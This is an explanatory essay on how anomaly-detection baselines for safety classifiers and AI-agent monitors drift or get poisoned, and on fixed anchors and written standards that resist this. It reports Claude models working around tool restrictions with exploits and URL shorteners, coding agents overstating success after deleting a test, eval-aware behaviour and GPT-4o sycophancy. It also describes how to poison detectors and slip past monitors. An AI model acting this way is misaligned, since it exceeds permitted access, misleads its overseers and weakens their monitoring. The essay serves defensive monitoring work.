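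A neural network classifier has no centre to measure from, so its anchor would be a fixed set of labelled cases on which every version must reach a minimum score. SESG's deployment tests lack such a minimum. A fixed set protects only against changes that affect the cases in it, and an attacker who learns what it contains can target cases outside it.

### When to adopt a new baseline

If legitimate use has changed, the operator needs evidence that a new baseline would be better. *Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) describes a method that gets this evidence by comparing the accuracy of two learners. The stable learner trains on everything it has seen and makes all the predictions, while the reactive learner trains only on a short window of recent cases. When the stable learner does sufficiently worse than the reactive one over that window, the method replaces the stable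 learner. On two artificial problems and three real datasets (meeting scheduling, electricity prediction and malware detection), this worked as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory.

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels. If a safety classifier labels its own data, an attacker can make the reactive learner look more accurate by sending items the learner already accepts. The window may also be too short to contain old attacks. A reactive learner that was not trained on last year's jailbreaks loses no accuracy on a month of traffic without them, so an operator should test it on old attacks before making it the new baseline.

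A brief run of unusual cases can also cause a needless replacement. Gibbons et al. (2020) therefore treat a drift alarm as provisional. When its sensitive alarm goes off, their method enters a separate reactive state, in which it responds quickly to real drift and eliminates most false alarms.

Without labels, an operator can at least wait for new behaviour to settle. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, a Linux extension that did this. It monitored system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and paired each call with each of the five before it. For every program, it kept two profiles of these pairs. It raised alarms using the active profile, which stayed fixed until it was replaced, and added each new pair to the candidate profile as it appeared.

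pH copied the candidate over the active profile once the program had stopped producing new pairs for long enough. If N is the number of calls so far and L is the number up to the last new pair, the main condition was

N / L > r

where r is a ratio chosen by the user. With r = 4, a program whose last new pair appeared at call 10,000 had to get past call 40,000 without another one.

This rule checks whether behaviour is stable, and a repeated attack can be stable too. To keep a burst of strange behaviour from being learned as normal, pH erased the candidate profile if more than 12 of a process's last 128 calls were anomalous. But to stop endless false alarms, it also adopted the candidate profile once a program had produced a set number of scattered anomalies. Somayaji and Forrest recommended setting that number to at least 20 on a settled system.

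One of Somayaji and Forrest's test attacks, a backdoor in the remote login program SSH, produced only five anomalies. With the limit at 20 anomalies, a fifth use of the backdoor would have taken the total to 25, and pH would have started to treat it as normal. They acknowledge an ongoing risk that pH could learn to accept intrusions.

Waiting for stability also left some programs without protection. Simple programs such as the one that handles logins settled within a day or two, but the web browser Netscape and the text editor Emacs tended never to settle, so pH never responded to their anomalies. Other programs settled too soon. The program that controls the display makes many repetitive calls, so it quickly got an active profile, and ordinary user actions then looked anomalous. In the worst cases, pH froze the user's session. Somayaji and Forrest suggested taking time into account as well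 as the number of calls. A busy safety classifier would also need to account for time, because at a thousand requests a minute it would reach 40,000 requests in 40 minutes, before it had seen a night or a weekend.

pH made most of its mistakes cheaper by delaying calls instead of blocking them. The delay doubled with each recent anomaly. In the tests it was 0.64 seconds per call after four anomalies, and the same setting gives nearly three minutes after twelve. Delays alone stopped one of three test attacks. To stop the other two, pH also had to prevent suspicious processes from launching new programs.

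### Limiting what one source can change

A baseline is harder to poison if extreme values have little effect on it. Suppose legitimate values follow a bell curve and an attacker supplies 5% of the data, all of it 3 standard deviations above the centre. The mean moves by 0.15 standard deviations and the median by only 0.07. If the attacker's values are 30 standard deviations above the centre, the mean moves by 1.5 and the median still moves by 0.07. But an attacker who supplies more than half of the data can move the median anywhere.

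The median's advantage is smaller against gradual poisoning, because the attacker already avoids extreme values. A median also limits the influence of any small group, whether legitimate or malicious. If 5% of legitimate users start using a service in a new way, they move the median no further than the attacker did, and the baseline may keep excluding them until their behaviour becomes common.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tried a similar approach on a detector of traffic floods in a large computer network. The original detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which traffic varied most. It treated variation in those directions as normal and flagged large departures from them. An attacker could add useless traffic, called chaff, along the route of a planned flood. The chaff made traffic on that route vary more, PCA counted that variation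 as normal, and the flood no longer stood out.

In tests on data from Abilene, an American research network, adding 10% to the volume of traffic made the detector miss seven times as many floods, Rubinstein reports in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*. An attacker who knew all present and future traffic could add the same amount and raise the share of missed floods tenfold, to 38%. By adding 30%, this attacker could raise it above 90%, though Rubinstein and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic and warn that so much added traffic might be noticed.

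ANTIDOTE, an improved detector, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (the median distance of values from their own median) instead of a large variance. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. With these robust estimates, it missed far fewer floods than the original detector under poisoning, on nearly all routes, and it was about as accurate without poisoning.

The researchers also tested poisoning spread over many weeks. The PCA detector retrained from scratch every week, after removing whatever the previous version had flagged. The attacker added a little more chaff each week, so some always got past the previous version and into the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that raising the chaff by 5% or 15% a week greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took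 many weeks to work but were stealthier.

Rubinstein and colleagues had to simulate the traffic for this test. The real traffic changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The simulation kept legitimate behaviour stable between weeks, so it can't show whether a detector could separate gradual poisoning from real drift.

An operator can also limit how much each account contributes to the baseline. Suppose 10,000 legitimate accounts each send 10 requests a day, and one attacker sends 5,000. The attacker supplies 4.8% of the data. If the baseline learns from at most 10 requests per account per day, that share falls to 0.01%, and the attacker would need 500 accounts to get it back to 4.8%. The cap works only if accounts are hard to create or steal. It also reduces the influence of heavy legitimate users, such as a company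 that sends all its requests through one account, so the classifier may block more of their requests.

Threat data needs similar limits, even when every label is correct. In another experiment, Rubinstein added spam messages containing many ordinary words to the training data of an open-source spam filter. They made up 1% of the training messages, but the filter's false positive rate rose to 40%. The messages were spam, so checking the labels would not have helped. A safety classifier could similarly start flagging harmless requests if it learned from many confirmed jailbreaks that attackers had padded with harmless text. SESG reduces this risk by training on harmless requests in the same style.

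### A slow learner that can overrule a fast one

If a system has a fast learner and a slow one, the operator has to decide which to trust when they disagree. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) prove in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that in one setting it helps to let the slow learner override the fast one.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward from that choice. An advertising platform faces this problem when it tries to find the ad that gets the most clicks. An attacker can corrupt some of the rewards, for example with a bot that keeps triggering a competitor's ad without clicking on it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total corruption, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round.

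A standard learner tries the options in turn and drops one when its average reward is clearly lower than another's. It bases these decisions on few observations, so an attacker who corrupts the early rounds can make it drop the best option permanently. Lykouris and colleagues instead run two copies of the learner:

1. In each round, the system picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Only the chosen copy learns from that round.
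2. Each copy drops options from its own list. The slow copy requires slightly more evidence.
3. When the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy has to drop it too.
4. If the fast copy has no options left, the system uses one from the slow copy's list.

If the total corruption is C = 100 units, the slow copy runs in about one round in a hundred and receives one unit on average. With 99% probability, it receives at most ln(100) + 3 ≈ 7.6 units while it is still comparing options. The attacker knows the probabilities but can't predict which copy will run, so it can't target the slow one.

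Suppose the attacker tricks the fast copy into dropping the best option, A, and keeping B. The slow copy eventually finds that B is worse and removes it from both lists. The fast copy's list is then empty, so the system goes back to A.

The guarantee concerns regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Let T be the number of rounds, δ the allowed probability of failure, and Δ(a) the difference between the average rewards of the best option and option a. Apart from constant factors, the regret is at most

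Σ log(KT/δ) / Δ(a) without corruption, and

K·C·Σ [log(KT/δ)]² / Δ(a) with corruption C

where each sum covers every option except the best. The system therefore learns about as well as the standard method when nobody interferes, and its losses grow in proportion to C when someone does. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that growth proportional to C is unavoidable for any method that keeps its regret logarithmic without corruption.

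The two-copy version works only if C is known in advance. Otherwise, the system runs more copies, each about half as often as the last, and a slower copy can always override a faster one. For a million rounds, it needs about 20 copies. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the guarantee, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists extensions to several related problems.

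This is good support for giving a slow learner authority over a fast one, but the slow copy ignores most rounds, whereas a baseline with a low learning rate takes in every item and gives each one little weight. Random sampling reduces the total corruption the slow copy receives but not the attacker's share. If 5% of all traffic is hostile, so is about 5% of a random sample. Over a million rounds, C could then reach 50,000, and the bound would be larger than all the reward available. Like a long window, the method protects only against an attacker with a limited budget.

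The setting also differs from a safety classifier's. Apart from the corruption, each option's average reward stays constant, so the system can safely drop an option for good. Legitimate use of a classifier drifts. A bandit also has a fixed list of options and gets a reward after each choice, whereas a classifier receives endlessly varied requests and its operator seldom finds out whether a blocked request was harmless. The theorem would fit better if an operator were choosing between a few versions of a classifier and could measure how well each one did.

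Sampling also helps a baseline because people may be able to label 1% of the traffic when they couldn't label all of it. A slow learner trained on those labels could correct a fast one even under steady poisoning, as long as the labels were right. This protection would come from the labels and wouldn't depend on the theorem.

### Testing for drift

An operator can also run a statistical test that collects evidence of small changes. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a total S and updates it with each observation x:

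S becomes max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal average, k is an allowance for small deviations, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 5, measured in standard deviations. While nothing has changed, each observation lowers S by 0.5 on average until S reaches zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation, S gains about 0.5 per observation and the alarm sounds after about ten observations. A lasting rise of 0.4 standard deviations is smaller than the allowance, so S doesn't build up steadily.

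To catch gradual poisoning, the operator has to keep μ fixed instead of updating it from recent traffic.

Leong tested drift alarms on four safety classifiers. The main alarm used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a frozen set of earlier scores. For each possible score, the test calculates the fraction of each set at or below that score. Its result is the largest difference between the two fractions. If 90% of the old scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the largest difference is at least 0.3.

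Each of 800 trials began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. The alarm correctly detected the change in 86.8% of trials. With a window of 100, detection took 39.7 prompts on average. The alarm eventually sounded in every trial, but some trials counted as failures because it sounded before the change or also sounded on a separate stream with no change.

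False alarms would be a problem in live use. Depending on the classifier, the alarm sounded on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams. A service with a thousand requests a minute handles 2,880 streams of that length a day, so even a 2% rate would mean about 58 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce them but slow detection.

The alarm detects changes in scores, which don't necessarily mean the classifier has become less accurate. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would set off the alarm. The alarm can also miss attacks that fool the classifier. Leong took 22 attacks that had made one classifier label harmful prompts as safe and fed them to that classifier as a stream. Their scores mostly looked like those of harmless prompts, and the alarm failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

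Comparing the scores with a second classifier's worked better. Of 49 attack prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard's scores differed enough to raise an alarm on 37. This check is weaker if the attacker has access to both classifiers. In another test, which used two closely related classifiers, such an attacker fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

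A small but steady stream of new items is also hard to detect. The KS test caught at least 80% of cases only once new items made up 20% of the traffic. In a simulation, CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, but it took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate is uncertain when harmless prompts come from varied sources. The rate rose to 100% in one such run but stayed near 6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

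The KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on mixed traffic. Setting a new threshold from a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. An operator who takes that sample from live traffic needs to check it first, since an attacker may have contributed to it.

Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers' decisions automatically after an alarm. The method starts with old labelled examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. It then uses the weighted examples to choose plausible labels for each new item, aiming to include the correct label 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the method scored every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. Equal weights are no better than no weights, so the method had stopped adapting without reporting an error.

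On known jailbreaks, the set of plausible labels for Llama Guard included the correct one only 55.5% of the time. Compressing the classifier's internal representations to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised this to 88.5%. The test was unusually hard because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. Still, an operator could have caught the failure by checking whether the weights differed, or by having people label a few new items and comparing the results.

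### Letting legitimate change through

A drift alarm should therefore lead to an investigation instead of an automatic update. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide for operators of anomaly detectors, recommends freezing updates when the drift looks suspicious and having an analyst approve any large change. One of its suggested triggers is a change of more than 20% in an important feature. If the operator measures this against the previous version, ten successive increases of 5% would each pass, although they compound to 63%. The operator should instead measure the change against a fixed anchor.

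Suppose the baseline in the earlier example reaches its total limit because customers have started to upload whole spreadsheets. The operator quarantines the new data for two weeks to give staff and users time to report attacks hidden in it. This delay keeps the baseline at least two weeks out of date. If legitimate use moves by 0.01 radii a day, the delay adds 0.14 radii to the lag. Quarantine also does not stop poisoning that nobody discovers before the two weeks end.

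After the two weeks, staff read a random sample of 300 items, which takes five hours at a minute each. If they find nothing harmful, the operator can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the data is harmful, because if the share were larger, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful items less than 5% of the time. This assumes that staff recognise harmful items, so the check could miss gradual poisoning, in which each item may be harmless by itself and matter only because of where it moves the classifier's boundary.

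The operator therefore also needs to test the new baseline on known attacks. If accepting spreadsheets would let one of those attacks through, the operator can give spreadsheets a separate category with its own boundary, as an ART network does with an input that doesn't fit. If the new baseline passes, the operator releases it in stages and saves it as a second anchor. Until then, the operator can escalate unusual spreadsheets instead of blocking them.

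A two-week quarantine may be too long when behaviour changes overnight. An operator that couldn't prepare for the change can shorten the quarantine and read a larger sample. Reviewers can also become careless after approving many harmless changes, so a human check like SESG's works best when people see only the changes that need judgement.

If a bad update is approved anyway, the operator can restore an earlier version, but it must also find and remove the poisoned data, or the next round of training will bring the problem back. Suppose the operator discovers in week 10 that the poisoning began in week 1. If it kept only the last four versions besides the week 0 anchor, all four are contaminated. The anchor is clean, but restoring it also undoes ten weeks of legitimate changes, which the operator must then add again using checked data.

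## What if the monitored AI supplies its own baseline?

A classifier that screens requests learns what is normal from thousands of users, most of whom are not attackers. An operator may also want to monitor an AI agent, an LLM that carries out tasks by running commands, browsing websites and using other software. That monitor might learn its baseline almost entirely from the agent's own past actions.

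Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) doesn't help here, because it rises to 19 radii when one party supplies 95% of the data and disappears at 100%. Capping each account's contribution doesn't help either, because there is only one account.

If many agents all run the same model, they count as one source for the baseline, so pooling their records doesn't make the baseline independent of the monitored AI. In a pool of 1,000 agents, each supplies only 0.1% of the data, but they share the model's tendencies, and a new version of the model can change all 1,000 on the same day.

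The agent doesn't have to intend this. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, its monitor has a window of 10,000 actions, and a new model version starts to delete files more readily. The baseline absorbs about 63% of the change in five days and 95% in fifteen, after which the extra deletions look normal. A change of task shifts the baseline in the same way. An agent that moves from writing reports to clearing out old databases ought to delete more, but a monitor that only counts deletions can't distinguish this from the model change.

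### A frozen record and a rolling one

*From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of network security logs, warns that statistical baselines catch abrupt changes but may lose sensitivity to strange behaviour that persists, an effect it calls baseline normalisation. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) looked for the same effect in simulated agents.

In the first scenario, the agent chose among six tools. At first about 75% of its choices were safe, such as reading data, 20% were moderately risky, such as sending data, and 5% were risky. From step 50 the mix moved gradually towards 15% safe, 75% moderately risky and 10% risky. The rules permitted all six tools, so a checker for rule violations found none. In the second scenario, the agent passed work down longer and longer chains of delegation. In the third, its choice of tools shifted as if someone had changed its instructions.

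One detector compared the agent's recent choices with a rolling record of its own history, and the other compared them with a fixed snapshot from the first 50 steps.

| Simulated drift | Rolling score, peak | Rolling score, end | Frozen score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier tools | 0.388 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Longer delegation | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.389 |
| Changed instructions | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.213 |

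In the scenario with riskier tools, the rolling score peaked at step 261 and had fallen by almost a third by step 299, although the agent had not returned to its old habits. Fernandez attributes the fall to the agent's new choices entering the history. Chance may explain some of it, because each scenario ran only once and a 30-step rolling window gives a noisy estimate of how the agent uses six tools.

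The rolling score still ended above the frozen one in two of the three scenarios, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The rolling score covers only the mix of tools, while the frozen one also includes their average risk and the length of the delegation chains. A fairer test would set both detectors to the same false alarm rate and compare how soon each raised an alarm. With a threshold of 0.20, the frozen detector took 80 steps to detect the longer delegation and more than 200 to detect each of the other changes.

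A frozen record also becomes misleading when the agent's work changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that a baseline should be specific to the type of scenario and to what the agent has accumulated so far, such as plans from earlier sessions. It suggests running the agent repeatedly through the same scenario to see how much its behaviour normally varies. It also cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected drift faster than static thresholds did. The anomalies in that study included changed goals and sudden jumps in cost. An operator could reasonably use a rolling record to catch sudden changes and a frozen one to catch gradual changes.

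A new model version is easier to handle because the operator knows when it arrives. As with a classifier update, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and staff can review any extra file deletions before the change reaches the live baseline.

### Common conduct and acceptable conduct

Even a perfectly up-to-date record only describes what an agent usually does. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes monitors that look for anomalies in signals such as runtime behaviour from those that interpret an agent's actions against task goals, expectations or safety requirements. Only the second kind can flag behaviour that is routine for the agent.

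Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behavior. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

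Suppose an operator trains a monitor on records like these before anyone has reviewed them. The agent has met a restriction 100 times, found a way around it 70 times and stopped 30 times. A monitor that scores actions by their frequency will rate stopping as the more unusual response. It could even raise an alarm when a better-trained version of the agent starts to stop every time. (These numbers are invented. Anthropic reported examples of unintended actions, which can't show how often Claude works around restrictions in general.)

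A classifier can avoid this problem by working from a description of prohibited conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a testing environment. When it finds this behavior, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Even daily escape attempts should keep triggering it, unless someone retrains it to treat them as normal.

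Fernandez's frozen score also contains a judgement of this kind. Fernandez gave each tool a risk value in advance, from 0.10 for reading data to 0.90 for risky delegation, and no record of the agent's behaviour could have supplied those values. *MCPShield* (2026) monitors the tool servers that agents connect to. It compares a baseline period with a recent one and has a language model rate the drift from 1 to 5. The model has instructions to treat change alone as harmless and to look for signals such as reading sensitive files or requesting API keys.

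The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) nevertheless favoured anomaly detection as the most practical way to detect AI systems escaping human control, because it can find threats nobody has seen before. The same study reports that anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that human-written descriptions of known threats have historically worked better. For an agent, a list of prohibited actions can cover the known problems, and staff can use anomalies to decide where to look for new ones.

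Some misconduct is rare overall but still too common for a frequency-based monitor to catch all of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents worked on software. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A language model with a written rubric found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset. A monitor that flags the most unusual 1% of sessions could catch at most 56% of those cases, even if it ranked all of them as more unusual than every honest session.

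The rate was only 0.1% in the sessions from Transluce, the research group that did the study. The agents and their tasks probably differed, so the reason for the gap is unclear. But the rubric was the same for both collections, whereas the normal rate of overselling in a baseline learned from one would have been 18 times the rate in a baseline learned from the other.

Test records can also be a poor guide to real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated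 purpose was correct. A monitor that learned from the evaluation records would therefore tolerate more bad decisions than the agent makes in real use.

### A model that learned to please

In April 2025, user feedback helped change a model's behavior in a single update. This case involved training an LLM rather than a safety classifier, but a baseline could fail in the same way the pre-release checks did.

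OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which rate each response on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

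Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that decision wrong. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

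A baseline learned from live responses would have adapted long before the rollback. OpenAI's first statement, copied on Longterm Wiki, puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Even if each of them had sent only one message a week, a window of ten million responses would have filled in under four hours.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's statement links to a section on avoiding it in a version dated 11 April, two weeks before the update. But none of OpenAI's deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy, so a model could be sycophantic and still pass. OpenAI said it would add such tests and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

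### People also get used to things

Human reviewers may not notice when a baseline has gone wrong, because their own sense of what is normal can shift in the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a clearly unsafe practice comes to seem normal because it doesn't immediately cause a disaster.

Vaughan's original example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had found seals damaged by hot gas after several earlier flights. The design was not supposed to allow any such damage, but because the shuttles kept coming back safely, NASA and its contractor came to accept it as a tolerable risk. Each flight looked acceptable compared with the ones before it, though not with the original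 design. A monitor with a rolling baseline likewise compares new behavior with recent behavior.

Frequent alerts can also make people less responsive. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about tests and treatments. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. However, the study found no evidence that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time. Cutting repetitive alerts may therefore help more than regularly replacing the reviewers.

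Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Most of an agent's sessions are probably harmless, so someone who reads them all day is in much the same position as the volunteers when tools were rare.

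An operator can measure the problem by planting known bad sessions among those that staff review. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If a reviewer misses 12 of 40 planted sessions, they are probably missing real ones too. The operator should choose the planted sessions by a fixed standard, because choosing them based on what reviewers have recently rejected would leave out anything the reviewers have learned to tolerate.

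### Written standards as anchors

A written standard can serve as that anchor because it doesn't change when an agent's habits or a reviewer's expectations do. The simplest kind is a factual claim about the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's documentation with its measured behaviour over a period such as 30 days. If the documented response limit is 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220, the system flags the mismatch, which could come from drift, an overloaded server or tampering. The same record might show that the agent refuses 3% of requests, but the right refusal rate depends on what people ask it to do.

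OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how their models should behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from the constitution that asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. According to cheema, Anthropic's automated audits scored 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had influenced something the model did. A baseline learned from those audits would treat this influence as ordinary, although by the constitution's standard it is a possible failure that someone should investigate. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the models' behaviour.

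Staff have to turn a standard into a set of test cases before it is useful to a monitor. For a rule against working around restrictions, they could label several hundred sessions in which an agent ran into a paywall, a missing permission or a broken tool. Some cases will be hard to label. An agent has probably broken the rule if it uses a URL shortener to get past a limit on its tools, but probably not if it downloads a file from a second official server because the first is down.

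A serious objection is that written rules also lag behind the world and can be wrong. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A standard written for older uses can leave out the most important new ones. If a rule is mistaken, a monitor anchored to it will enforce the mistake consistently. The developer also writes the rules for its own models, so it may be tempted to make them lenient, or to normalize deviance in the standard itself by relaxing rules that a model keeps breaking.

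A public revision history makes this easier to detect. OpenAI dates each version of the Model Spec, so outsiders can check that the rule against sycophancy came before the model update that violated it. If a company replaces its standard without keeping the old text available, outsiders can't tell whether it rewrote the standard to match the model's behavior.

The test cases help with revisions too. Suppose a developer wants to change "stop at any paywall" to "stop at any paywall unless the publisher offers a free copy elsewhere". Staff relabel the 500 existing cases under the new wording, and 14 change from prohibited to allowed. Staff can read all 14 before the rule takes effect. If one shows an agent using a stolen password to reach the "free" copy, the new wording is too loose.
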